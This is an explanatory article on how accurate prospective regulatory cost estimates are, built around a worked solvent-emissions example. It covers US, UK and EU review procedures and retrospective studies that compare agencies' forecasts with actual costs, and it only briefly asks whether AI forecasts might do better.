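# How accurate prospective policy impact estimates are, and whether AI should make them

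## What is a prospective policy impact estimate, and how is one made?

A prospective policy impact estimate is a forecast of a policy's costs and benefits, made before the policy takes effect. Governments use these forecasts to decide whether to adopt a regulation and how strict to make it. Economists call them "ex ante" estimates, and call estimates made after the policy has operated retrospective or "ex post". In the United States, the forecast appears in a regulatory impact analysis, an official document setting out a proposed rule's expected costs and benefits and the alternatives to it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, called an ex ante estimate "no more than an informed guess" in its 2005 report to Congress, *Validating Regulatory Analysis*.

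An agency that regularly overstates the costs of its rules will tend to choose weaker rules than it should, or stricter ones if it regularly understates them. Language models can now produce numerical forecasts too, which raises the practical question of whether their estimates would be more accurate than the agencies' own.

### One rule from start to finish

Suppose an agency wants to cut emissions of a solvent from 100 factories. The figures below for plants, emissions and compliance cost follow a worked example in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), a study from the research institute Resources for the Future. The health figures are invented.

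The agency begins with the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Each plant emits 100 units of solvent a day, and the agency assumes this would continue. The assumption could easily be wrong, because solvent prices might rise or a state law might already be pushing the plants to cut back. Before a rule takes effect, the analyst has to model the world both with and without it. Afterwards, the analyst can observe what happens with the rule but can never observe what would have happened without it. Harrington and colleagues therefore regard every baseline as somewhat arbitrary, and constructing baselines as one of the most contentious parts of the work.

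Next the agency counts who must comply. It may know how many factories exist but not how many use the process the rule covers. If it estimated 100 and the true number were 150, the total cost would be 50% higher than estimated, even if every other figure were correct.

The rule caps emissions at 25 units per plant per day but doesn't specify how to meet the cap, so the agency has to predict each firm's compliance strategy, the method it will choose. The agency expects every plant to install a filter, but some might switch to a water-based cleaner, which could be cheaper. Firms usually know their options better than the agency does, though they too may miss savings until they assign staff to the problem.

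A filter costs $200,000, so the unit cost is $200,000 per plant and the total for 100 plants is $20 million. Emissions fall by 75 units a day at each plant, or 7,500 units a day in total, so the cost is about $2,670 for each unit of daily emissions removed.

To estimate the benefits, the agency uses health studies to predict that the cut will prevent 300 hospital admissions a year. It values each at $25,000, for a total of $7.5 million a year. If the solvent also killed people, the agency would apply a standard figure called the value of a statistical life. Economists derive this figure from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

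The firms pay for the filters at once, while the benefits arrive over the three years that the filters last. To compare the two, the agency discounts future amounts, which means that it shrinks them by a fixed percentage for every year of delay. Net present benefits are

NPB = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0, 1, …, T,

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate and T is the last year in the analysis. American agencies generally report results at both 3% and 7%. With running costs left out, the sums in millions of dollars are:

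| Year | Benefit minus cost | Present value at 3% | Present value at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.00 | −20.00 | −20.00 |
| 1 | 7.50 | 7.28 | 7.01 |
| 2 | 7.50 | 7.07 | 6.55 |
| 3 | 7.50 | 6.86 | 6.12 |
| Net present benefits | | **+1.21** | **−0.32** |

The rule passes at the lower rate and fails at the higher one, with the same filters and the same patients. I have chosen nothing exotic here

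: a rule whose benefits lie decades away is far more sensitive to the rate than this one.

A mistaken baseline would distort the estimate more. Suppose the plants were actually emitting only 50 units a day. The filters would still cost $20 million but would remove 2,500 units instead of 7,500, at a cost of $8,000 per unit. If the health gains shrank in proportion, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits by about $12.9 million at the 3% rate.

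Few real analyses produce a figure this tidy, because agencies often cannot quantify every effect. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (Graham and Noe, 2026) cites a survey by the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner of 106 major rules from 2010 to 2013. Agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two.

### Which costs the analysis includes

The $20 million for filters is the kind of cost that agencies nearly always count. Harrington and colleagues adapted a taxonomy of the costs of environmental regulation and marked which of them a regulatory impact analysis typically covered in the 1990s:

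| Type of cost | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Capital and operating spending on compliance, private or public | Yes |
| Government monitoring and enforcement | Rarely |
| Legal costs, waiting time, worker health, changed maintenance needs, effects on other pollutants or natural resources | Sometimes |
| Shifted management attention, disrupted production | No |
| Stimulus to clean technology (a saving) | No |
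| Product substitution, discouraged investment, retarded innovation | No |
| Unemployment, plant closures | Sometimes |

When analysts leave out a cost, it is usually because they lack credible data or the resources to use the data that exist. Some costs also make little sense to estimate for a single rule. For example, a factory manager may spend a day a week on regulation, but it is hard to tell how much of that day is due to a rule on solvents.

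Some omissions make cost estimates too low, and others make them too high. Models of the whole economy, which trace how higher prices in one sector affect purchases and production elsewhere, have put the long-run social cost of regulation 30 to 50 percent above direct compliance spending. But Harrington and colleagues expect these wider effects to be negligible for a rule that touches one industry. Studies of hidden costs inside firms disagree widely. One study of the steel industry found that a dollar of reported pollution spending could be associated with as much as $12 in total cost, while another, covering 11 industries, found about 80 cents, which suggests savings elsewhere in production. Agencies sometimes count savings. In their analyses of vehicle emission standards, they included the better fuel economy and lower maintenance that came with computerized fuel injection. They have also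 counted indirect costs, such as the time motorists would spend in the queue for vehicle inspections.

### Who makes the estimates, and under what rules

In the United States, the agency that writes a rule also writes the analysis. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a part of OMB, then reviews both. Graham and Noe, who both worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, put its staff at 40 to 60 since 1990 and its annual budget at less than $10 million. They think agencies do too little cost-benefit analysis and do much of it poorly.

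Agencies' duty to analyze their rules comes mainly from Executive Order 12866 of 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs rulemaking, does not explicitly require this analysis. Under the order, agencies must fully analyze "economically significant" rules, chiefly those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, and assess other "significant" rules in less depth. The solvent rule, at $20 million, would probably not need the full analysis. Courts can also require agencies to consider cost. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to do so before deciding that a regulation was "appropriate and necessary".

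President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump rescinded that change in January 2025. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list of pending rules dated May 21, again gives the $100 million figure. Trump also reversed Biden's revision of Circular A-4, OMB's manual for these analyses. The 2003 version has agencies use the 3% and 7% discount rates. Biden's OMB replaced it in 2023 with a version that set a single default rate of 2%, at which the solvent rule would gain $1.63 million. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) recalls objecting as a peer reviewer that a single rate (1.7% in the draft) gave false precision. Trump ordered a return to the 2003 text in Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), and OMB reinstated it in February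 2025, when the 2023 version had applied to new proposals for less than a year.

Other changes since January 2025 affect which rules get reviewed and how fast:

- Historically independent regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, must now submit their significant rules to OIRA, under Executive Order 14215 and the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).
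- For each new regulation, agencies must identify at least ten existing ones for elimination.
- OIRA's review of a deregulatory action now has a presumptive limit of 28 or 14 days, depending on complexity, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025). OMB has also told agencies to skip public notice and comment when they repeal rules that are "facially unlawful".

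Repeals also depend on prospective estimates. *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (Revell, 2026) reports that the administration's 2026 plan covers 702 rules, with projected savings of $1.5 trillion. Estimating the savings from a repeal takes more than reversing the rule's original estimate, because some costs can't be recovered. For example, once the factories have bought their filters, repealing the solvent rule will not return the $20 million.

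In October 2026, Greg Leiserson of the Tax Law Center at New York University proposed ending the requirement for cost-benefit analysis of rules on taxes, Social Security and other transfer programs. According to the Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation*, he argues that the conventions of cost-benefit analysis do not make sense for these rules and that applying them slows and distorts rulemaking.

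The European Commission prepares impact assessments for proposals it expects to have significant economic, social or environmental effects, and its Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the drafts. Under its "evaluate first" principle, the Commission should assess how an existing law has worked before proposing to revise it.

British departments follow the Treasury's appraisal manual, the Green Book, and the Regulatory Policy Committee has scrutinized their assessments of new regulation. According to Cordes, the British discount rate is 3.5%. The Treasury multiplies expected consumption growth, 2% a year, by 1.0, a number that reflects how much less an extra pound is worth to people as they grow richer, then adds 1.5% for pure preference for the present. At 3.5%, the solvent rule's benefits would exceed its costs by about $1 million.

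### How often anyone checks

People very rarely check these estimates against what a policy actually did, at least in the United States. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) counted 113,798 final rules that federal agencies had published between 1981 and its 2005 report. It had reviewed 20,393 of them, and 1,119 were "major", mostly because of their expected economic impact. Many major rules only move money from taxpayers to the beneficiaries of federal programs. Excluding those left 190 with estimated costs or benefits of more than $100 million a year for the private sector or for state and local governments. As far as OMB knew, nobody had checked what most of those 190 had actually cost and achieved.

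No general rule required agencies to compare their forecasts with results. The Regulatory Flexibility Act makes them plan periodic reviews of rules that burden small businesses, but those reviews need not include such a comparison. Agencies also have little reason to make one voluntarily, because a retrospective study takes money and staff, and its findings may embarrass the agency that paid for it. Harrington and colleagues consulted more than 50 experts in their search for such studies. Some of the experts were sure that good evidence existed on particular rules, but the researchers could not find it for several of them, and their final sample was 25 rules.

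This has probably not changed much, but it is hard to be confident because no later count of the same breadth seems to exist. President Obama told agencies in 2011 to plan periodic reviews of their significant rules, but an agency can decide to keep or scrap a rule without revisiting the original forecast. The same is true of the current search for ten rules to eliminate. When OMB attempted its own comparison in 2005, it found 47 rules with usable later evidence, all issued between 1975 and 1996. The EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had issued 31 of them.

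## How can an estimate be compared with what really happened?

Checking the $20 million forecast for the solvent rule a few years later requires finding out what the factories spent and estimating how much of that they would have spent without the rule. Only the difference is a cost of the rule. Because nobody can observe the world without the rule, a retrospective estimate is partly hypothetical too.

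Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, names three things an agency is unsure of when it forecasts a rule's effects: what firms are doing now, what they will do in response to the rule, and what they would have done without it. The agency could in principle find out what firms are doing now, though it rarely knows this precisely. Their response can be observed once the rule is in force, but what they would have done without it remains a guess. Morgenstern still expects a retrospective estimate to be much closer to the truth than the forecast, but cautions that different people, with different biases and budgets, usually make the two estimates.

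Even what happened after a rule took effect is hard to measure. Firms tend to keep their costs confidential, and a plant often installs pollution controls while it is rebuilding for other reasons. In several of its case studies, the EPA had trouble separating the spending a rule required from other investments made at the same time.

### Ways of building the comparison

Bottom-up cost accounting repeats the agency's original calculation with later figures on how many plants had to comply, what they installed and what they paid for it. The EPA (2014) tried this on a handful of its rules. Public data often covered some of what its economists needed but seldom the costs, so they turned to engineering firms, equipment vendors and industry associations. Finding someone who could help usually took two or three rounds of phone calls, followed by weekly reminders. The economists started with organizations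 that had supplied data or comments when the EPA was writing the rule, so some of the evidence could come from people who had helped shape the forecast. The EPA wanted only to judge whether each forecast had been too high, too low or about right, and did not try to match the detail of the original analyses.

Studies of this kind can rest on very little evidence. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) reviews 28 published studies of 13 EPA rules. The one on locomotive emissions relied mainly on a single industry expert, and one on vehicle inspections used repair data from one Arizona county. Bottom-up studies also rarely adjust for events unrelated to the rule, such as a jump in the price of solvent. The Census Bureau once collected better data through a national survey of manufacturers' pollution spending. It ran the survey in every year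 but one from 1973 to 1994, then stopped for budgetary reasons. By the time of the EPA's report, it had repeated the survey only for 1999 and 2005.

Where a rule covers some plants and not others, the plants outside it can stand in for the missing world. The usual calculation is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (unregulated after − unregulated before)

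Suppose emissions at the regulated solvent plants fell from 100 units a day per plant to 25, while emissions at similar unregulated plants fell from 100 to 80 because solvent had become more expensive. The effect of the rule is (25 − 100) − (80 − 100) = −55 units a day per plant. Using this reduction instead of the full drop of 75 raises the cost for each unit of daily emissions removed from about $2,670 to about $3,640. The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which again nobody can observe.

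Morgenstern describes several studies of this kind. Gray and Shadbegian compared pulp and paper mills under a 1998 EPA rule with mills outside it. This was possible because both groups report their toxic releases to a public database. Lutter studied a Food and Drug Administration rule on *Salmonella* in egg farms. He had no unregulated eggs for comparison, so he compared human illness from the strain found in eggs with illness from strains common in poultry but not in eggs, before and after the rule. He could not rule out that the rule had no effect.

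Comparison groups can mislead when the rule also affects the unregulated plants. If the rule raises prices at the regulated plants, customers may move to unregulated competitors, whose output and emissions then rise. Subtracting that rise from the change at the regulated plants would exaggerate the rule's effect. Researchers can avoid this by choosing comparison plants from another industry, but those plants are less likely to have followed the same trends. The groups may also differ from the start. Harrington and Malinovskaya studied federally supported loans to sewage treatment plants by comparing borrowers with plants that had asked for a loan and not received one. The borrowers were already discharging cleaner water before the study period began.

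Trading schemes make actual costs easier to measure because they produce a price. Under the sulfur dioxide program that Congress created in 1990, a power plant needed one allowance for each ton it emitted, and plants could buy and sell allowances. A plant that could remove a ton for less than the market price gained by doing so and selling the allowance, while a plant with higher costs gained by buying one. The price therefore settles near the cost of the last ton removed, which economists call the marginal cost. Harrington and colleagues use permit prices as a measure of marginal cost, with some qualifications.

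Marginal cost is easy to confuse with average cost. A table of estimates for the sulfur dioxide program, reproduced by the EPA, lists a marginal cost of $291 a ton and an average cost of $174 from a retrospective study by Carlson and colleagues. Multiplying the price, which reflects marginal cost, by the number of tons would have overstated the total cost by about two-thirds. People have also compared the price with the wrong forecasts. Harrington and colleagues note that the gap between early estimates of up to $1,500 a ton and a 1999 price of about $150 became a standard example of government overestimation, although the $1,500 estimate came from industry.

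Prices can also differ from marginal costs if firms save allowances for later years or the rules restrict trading, as Fraas and colleagues point out. Lade and colleagues used the price of biofuel credits to check the EPA's forecast for its renewable fuel rule and found prices as much as 1,400% above the forecast in 2013. They treated the price as an upper limit on the cost, and speculation had probably inflated it. Under an emissions fee, by contrast, plants cut emissions until the next ton would cost more than the fee, so the marginal cost is clear in advance, but how far emissions will fall is uncertain.

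Some researchers simulate what would have happened without the policy, or reuse an existing estimate of it. Chan and colleagues compared the cost of the sulfur dioxide trading program in 2002 with that of a simulated uniform standard for every plant that produced the same total emissions. This is a good test of whether trading saved money, but it does not test the EPA's original forecast. According to the EPA, most research on the program makes this sort of comparison. Taylor, Spurlock and Yang studied efficiency standards for household appliances and reused the Department of Energy's own baseline. Morgenstern notes that this credits the standards with every improvement the department failed to foresee, including any that would have happened without them.

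The statistical studies account for outside events better, but they tend to address narrow questions, such as whether trading changed which equipment power plants bought. Very few of the 28 studies provide evidence on a rule's total cost, which is what agencies forecast.

### Five ways the solvent rule could turn out

Suppose the data were perfect and everyone agreed on the method. It could still be unclear whether a forecast was right. Harrington and colleagues show this with five possible outcomes for the rule on 100 plants:

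| | Forecast | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Daily emissions per plant, before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Daily emissions per plant, after | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Total cost | $20m | $10m | $30m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
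| Daily emissions removed | 7,500 | 7,500 | 11,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per unit removed | $2,667 | $1,333 | $2,667 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

In case 1, the filters cost half as much as the agency predicted, and everything else went as predicted. This is what most people mean when they say that an agency overestimated costs. In case 2, the agency undercounted the plants, as in the original example. The total cost was $10 million higher than it expected, but the emission cuts were also 50% larger.

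Case 3 is the mistaken baseline from the same example. The agency correctly predicted the cost per plant and the total cost, and every plant met the limit. One auditor could call the forecast accurate, while another could call it a serious underestimate because each unit removed cost three times as much as the agency had said. In case 4, the total cost is the same and the plants bought the filters, but emissions fell only to 50. A limit on emissions should normally prevent this, but it can happen if enforcement fails, or if the rule requires a particular device and the device works badly.

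In Case 5, the agency forecast the total cost exactly but got almost everything else wrong. There were twice as many plants as it had forecast, they were half as dirty, and the filters cost half as much. Its forecast was double the true cost per plant and a third below the true cost per unit removed.

The number of "overestimates" therefore depends on which row the researcher reads and how they treat firms that ignore a rule. Harrington and colleagues count a rule's cost as overestimated if it was lower than expected because few firms complied. They note that the rule's benefits were overestimated too, which makes this result much less welcome than the one in Case 1.

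Researchers also need to decide how close a forecast must be to count as accurate. Harrington and colleagues call a forecast accurate if the later cost falls within the forecast's own error range, or within 25% of its central figure. For the solvent rule, any total from $15 million to $25 million would qualify. Morgenstern also uses 25%, but measures it from the actual cost, so the range becomes $16 million to about $26.7 million. If the rule had cost $15.5 million, the forecast would be accurate by Harrington's definition but too high by Morgenstern's.

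### Why "usually too high" need not mean biased

Most surveys of these comparisons have found more overestimates of cost than underestimates, and an average ratio of forecast to actual cost above one. Simpson, an economist at the EPA, argues in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011) that neither finding is enough to show that agencies' forecasts are biased upward. In the statistical sense Simpson uses, a forecast is unbiased if it equals the average of the possible results.

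Take the ratio first. Suppose a rule will cost either 50 or 150, with equal chances. The unbiased forecast is 100. If the cost turns out to be 50, the ratio of forecast to result is 2; if it is 150, the ratio is 0.67. The average ratio is

½ × (100/50) + ½ × (100/150) = 1.33.

A researcher who averaged such ratios would conclude that the agency overestimates by a third, although its forecasts are right on average. This happens because a result below the forecast raises the ratio by more than an equally distant result above it lowers it. The bias follows from Jensen's inequality and grows as results approach zero. A rule that ended up costing almost nothing would have an enormous ratio and could dominate a whole sample's average.

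Counting overestimates avoids the problem with ratios, but it can make forecasts that are right on average look biased. If nine rules cost 50 each and a tenth costs 550, the average cost is 100. An agency that forecasts 100 for every rule is right on average but too high for nine of the ten. This happens because the costs are skewed, meaning that the rare expensive rule pulls the average well above the typical cost.

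Simpson gives reasons to expect regulatory costs to be skewed, though less dramatically than this. Total cost is usually the unit cost multiplied by the number of plants, and multiplying two uncertain quantities produces a long tail of high values even when each is symmetric. If both are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their product averages 0.25, but about 60% of results are lower. In Simpson's simulation of firms' lost profits, nearly the same share falls below the average. Innovation could have a similar effect if firms usually find a cheap way to comply but occasionally find none.

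Skew of the size Simpson calculates would explain a modest majority of overestimates, such as the 12 overestimates and 6 underestimates that Harrington and colleagues counted, but it would not easily explain a sample in which nearly every forecast was too high.

Simpson proposes a different test, which is to fit a straight line through pairs of forecasts and results:

result = α + β × forecast + error

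If forecasts are unbiased, α should be 0 and β should be 1, so each extra dollar of forecast cost goes with an extra dollar of actual cost on average. The errors should also be unrelated to the forecasts. Otherwise, an agency could use the relationship to improve its next forecast.

Finding the pairs was harder than Simpson expected. A later version of the list by Harrington and colleagues had 28 rules, but only seven had usable figures for total cost both before and after. Harrington and colleagues had judged the forecast for removing lead from gasoline accurate or too high, for example, without any retrospective analysis of the rule's costs. Simpson ended up with 18 pairs: six from the United States (only one of them an EPA rule), one from Ontario, three from the United Kingdom and eight from the Netherlands.

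The fitted slope was 0.948 (standard error 0.084), and the intercept was −0.092 billion dollars (standard error 0.132). Unbiased forecasts would give a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. Both estimates are within one standard error of those values, so Simpson could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. He concluded that it would be premature for policymakers to mark down official cost estimates.

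The test has little power, so it could easily miss a real bias. Simpson's standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly 0.77 to 1.13. If the slope were 0.77 and the intercept zero, forecasts would be about 30% too high. The interval for the intercept extends about $280 million in each direction, which is more than the entire forecast cost of seven of the 18 rules.

The mix of cases matters at least as much. The eight Dutch entries account for 87% of all the forecast spending. They are parts of a national environmental plan, such as "acidification" and "waste management", rather than single regulations, and their forecasts were unusually good, only 13% too high in total. The forecasts for the five rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration add up to $1,539 million and their later costs to $387 million, a fourfold overestimate, although a single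 rule on vinyl chloride accounts for most of it. These sums are so much smaller than the Dutch ones that they have little influence on a line fitted through all the cases. Simpson repeated the test with weights to allow for larger errors on costlier rules, and still could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. But 18 cases this varied are not enough to show whether any particular agency is biased.

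The forecasts had large errors. The ratio of forecast to actual result ranged from about 0.2, for a British hygiene rule affecting butchers' shops, to 11.2, for an American rule on lead in workplaces. Simpson thinks this inaccuracy is a more important finding than the absence of detectable bias, and the data support him.

### How rules come to be studied

Simpson calls the 18 cases a convenience sample, and the description fits nearly all of this literature, because researchers study the rules they can get data on. Rules for power plants are the best example, since federal agencies publish detailed figures on the plants' emissions, design and operating costs, often for individual boilers. About half of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed concern two trading programs for power plants, and 11 concern the sulfur dioxide program alone.

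Trading schemes attract economists for other reasons too. Permit prices are easy to observe, and the EPA quotes Harrington and colleagues as saying that economists "have a proprietary interest in the performance of economic incentives". Economists also have reason to investigate surprising results. Many experts had not expected power plants to switch between types of coal so easily, so it was natural to ask how the forecasts had gone wrong. Morgenstern quotes Hahn and Tetlock's warning that academics may pick rules to study that are likely to yield a publishable finding.

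This probably tilts the evidence toward overestimates. Harrington and colleagues found that agencies consistently overestimated unit costs for rules that use economic incentives, and those rules are heavily represented in their sample. However, some of the worst overestimates may be missing from any sample. Simpson notes that nobody can check the forecast for a rule that an agency never issued, and agencies may abandon rules when the forecast cost looks too high.

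The surveys also overlap. OMB took nine of the cases in its 2005 comparison from Harrington and colleagues, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it appears.

Resources for the Future tried to choose rules more systematically. It planned to study entire classes of regulation, such as every EPA standard for toxic air pollutants from industry, but the data were not good enough. Instead, it held two competitions for research proposals, one for its own staff and one for outsiders, and chose the winners partly for originality and scientific merit. Morgenstern, who reports the results, would like future cases to be chosen at random.

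The EPA came closer to a random sample. It began with 111 database entries for economically significant rules issued since 1995, then removed duplicates, minor amendments, rules not yet in force, rules that courts had sent back and rules that were too difficult to analyze. That left 42. It picked five pilot cases by hand, one of them from outside the list, and drew five more at random from the 42. It published preliminary results for five of these ten rules, including only one from the random draw. Its final report presented four case studies, which the agency said were too few to support broad conclusions about its cost estimates.

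## Do agencies overestimate what regulations cost?

Agencies have overestimated the total cost of their rules more often than they have underestimated it, at least for the environmental and workplace rules that researchers have checked. But the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) have overestimated and underestimated unit costs about equally often. Many of the errors, high or low, were by a factor of two or more.

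### The early comparisons

The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett made the first known comparison for the EPA in 1980. For five rules from the 1970s, it compared forecasts of capital spending with what companies reported spending from 1974 to 1977. According to Simpson, the EPA's forecast was too high for three of the five rules, and industry's forecast was too high for four. The EPA's errors ranged from 26% below reported spending to 156% above it. A sixth comparison, of new-car prices, was inconclusive.

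The spending figures came partly from the Census Bureau's survey of manufacturers, which did not separate spending by rule. A company's reported spending on water treatment could have been due to a state law or a different federal rule. The consultants thought the figures were good enough for a rough comparison, but Harrington and colleagues call this highly debatable.

In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, reviewed eight workplace rules that OSHA had issued between 1974 and 1989. Six of them had both a forecast and a later estimate:

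| Rule | Forecast cost | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | $1 billion | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead, 1978 (capital spending) | $150 million | $20 million |
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Slightly more |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6.0 million a year |
| Powered platforms, 1989 | Saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

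Simpson summarizes the review as finding that every numerical forecast was too high, but two of these six were too low. Hospitals spent slightly more on controlling ethylene oxide than OSHA had forecast, partly because managers feared lawsuits and did more than the rule required. The platform rule, which gave builders of high-rises more choice of equipment, saved less than OSHA expected because construction slumped.

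The four overestimates were large, but not all of them arose because firms found a cheaper way to do the same thing. In the lead industry, companies relied on hygiene and protective gear instead of the engineering controls that OSHA had priced. In 1994, sixteen years after the rule, the air in the plants still contained more lead than the rule allowed. The size of an overestimate also depends on who makes the later estimate. For cotton dust, the congressional figures imply that OSHA's forecast was 3.4 times too high, while a separate analysis that the economist Kip Viscusi reported in 1992 implies that it was about five times too high for capital spending and six times for running costs.

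Hart Hodges found much larger overestimates in a 1997 paper for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. He compared early and later cost figures for 12 rules and found that every early figure was too high, 11 of them at least double the later one. *Overestimating the Costs of Compliance with Environmental Regulation* (Arros and Brownlee, 2015) cites his paper to support the claim that early estimates are usually at least double the true cost and often ten times as high.

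Hodges's paper is poor evidence about agencies, because he concentrated on forecasts from the regulated industries, which have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Some of the later figures he compares these with are also forecasts. For chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, the table that Arros and Brownlee reproduce compares a 1988 estimate of $2.7 billion with a 1992 estimate of $3.8 billion. It lists the difference as a 41% overestimate, although the later figure is higher. The two estimates are also for different policies, the first for halving emissions within ten years and the second for ending them within eight.

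Some researchers in the 1990s thought that agencies' cost forecasts could be too low. In 1996, Fraas and Lutter examined five EPA rules on hazardous waste and found that the forecasts for three of them had left out an important group of wastes, including batteries and fluorescent lamps. The EPA later exempted those wastes, saving an estimated $200 million, and Fraas and Lutter inferred that the original forecasts should have included that amount.

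### Twenty-five rules in detail

Harrington and colleagues left out industry forecasts and judged each agency's forecast by their 25% test. Sorting the 25 rules in their appendix by agency gives these results:

| | Rules | Unit cost: too high / accurate / too low | Total cost: too high / accurate / too low / unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 10 | 3 / 3 / 4 | 4 / 3 / 1 / 2 |
| OSHA | 8 | 3 / 3 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 1 / 0 |
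| California | 4 | 4 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 0 / 2 |
| Other countries | 3 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0 / 2 |
| **All** | **25** | **12 / 7 / 6** | **12 / 5 / 2 / 6** |

The paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but the results table and the appendix both give two. Six is the number of unit-cost underestimates. The difference matters for Simpson's objection because skewed costs could easily explain 12 overestimates and six underestimates. But if each miss had a 60% chance of being an overestimate, at least 12 of the 14 misses would be overestimates only about 4% of the time. This calculation is rough because the rules weren't a random sample.

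In the version published in 2000, Harrington and colleagues expanded the sample to 28 rules and found that agencies had overestimated total cost for 14 and underestimated it for three. Simpson describes 11 of the 28 estimates as accurate, but he also counts 15 overestimates, which with the three underestimates would make 29 rules. His 11 probably include some rules whose total cost nobody could determine, as was the case for six rules in the working paper.

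The working paper's two underestimates of total cost were both for fairly small rules, the platform rule and the EPA's ban on the insecticide aldicarb. In 1988 the EPA expected the ban to cost $135 million. It correctly predicted what farmers would do instead but overestimated how well the substitutes would protect potatoes. A virus spread as a result and may have cost potato growers more than $100 million alone, although potatoes had accounted for only about 15% of aldicarb use. The EPA later allowed aldicarb again in some places.

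Agencies overestimated total cost for all five federal rules in the sample from before 1981, when the White House expanded its review of federal rules. Of the 13 later rules, they overestimated total cost for five, were accurate for four and underestimated it for two, while the accuracy of the other two estimates is unknown. Agencies seem to have improved, but the change may reflect a difference between agencies, because all five early rules came from OSHA and ten of the later ones came from the EPA. Unit-cost forecasts show little sign of a trend. For the early rules, two were too high, two were too low and one was accurate. For the later rules, four were too high, four were too low and five were accurate.

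Market incentives make a clearer difference. Eight of the 25 rules used tradable permits or fees, and agencies overestimated unit costs for seven of those. The other 17 rules show no tendency to overestimate unit costs, with five forecasts too high, six accurate and six too low. Total cost forecasts for these 17 rules were still more often too high than too low, by eight to two.

Some of the forecasts for market schemes were very inaccurate. In 1993 the air-quality agency for southern California predicted that permits to emit nitrogen oxides would sell for $11,257 in 1999. By 1997, buyers were paying about $1,800 for 1999 permits. Two of the other schemes were road charges. In Bergen, Norway, planners expected the charge to reduce traffic by 3%, but traffic fell by 6% to 7% in the first year.

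California's two rules without trading also cost less than forecast. In 1990 the state's air board expected low-emission technology to add $170 to the cost of a car, and in 1994 it lowered that to $114. The industry's estimate was $788. The board's 1998 survey put the actual figure at $83. The board also expected cleaner gasoline to cost 12 to 17 cents more per gallon, but the difference in 1998 was 5.4 cents. The EPA's forecast for its own cleaner gasoline rule was much more accurate. It expected an extra 2.3 cents per gallon, and in June 1998 the difference was 2.3 cents in New York, 2.0 in California and 1.8 in Texas.

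An estimate of total cost can be accurate because large errors in its parts cancel out. Ontario expected a program to monitor industrial wastewater to cost C$43.6 million. It cost C$50.9 million, which is close enough to count as accurate, but the province had overestimated the cost to metal mines by about 248%, and electric power companies paid almost twice what it had forecast.

Harrington and colleagues also left out a known large underestimate because their study covered only environmental and workplace rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had required cars to have a third brake light, mounted high in the center of the rear. According to a footnote in their paper, the light cost about twice what the agency had forecast. Including it would not have changed their result, but findings drawn mostly from EPA and OSHA rules may not hold for other agencies.

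### Vehicles, appliances and other countries

In 2002, Anderson and Sherwood compared the EPA's forecasts for six fuel rules and 11 vehicle emission standards with actual price changes. According to Simpson, most of the forecasts were too high, though the EPA's were usually closer than industry's. Prices are an imperfect check, since a carmaker can absorb part of a cost or raise prices for other reasons. OMB made its own comparison in 2005 and found 16 forecasts too high, 12 too low and 12 about right, a more balanced result than that of Harrington and colleagues.

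European studies, like the American ones, find that forecasts are more often too high than too low, but their samples are very small. In 2006, MacLeod and colleagues applied the 25% test to eight British rules and found five forecasts too high, two too low and one accurate. The same year, Oosterhuis and colleagues studied European Union environmental directives. They had usable figures for five, and the forecasts for four of these were at least twice the later cost. Forecasts for the Dutch environmental plan were unusually accurate, which they credited to good Dutch statistics, but five of the plan's eight parts still cost less than forecast.

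A 2005 analysis for the European Commission, which Arros and Brownlee quote, found few cases in which actual costs exceeded the forecast. It also reported anecdotal evidence suggesting that forecasters tended to underestimate the cost of public projects, such as wastewater treatment plants, but might overestimate what private companies would pay to comply.

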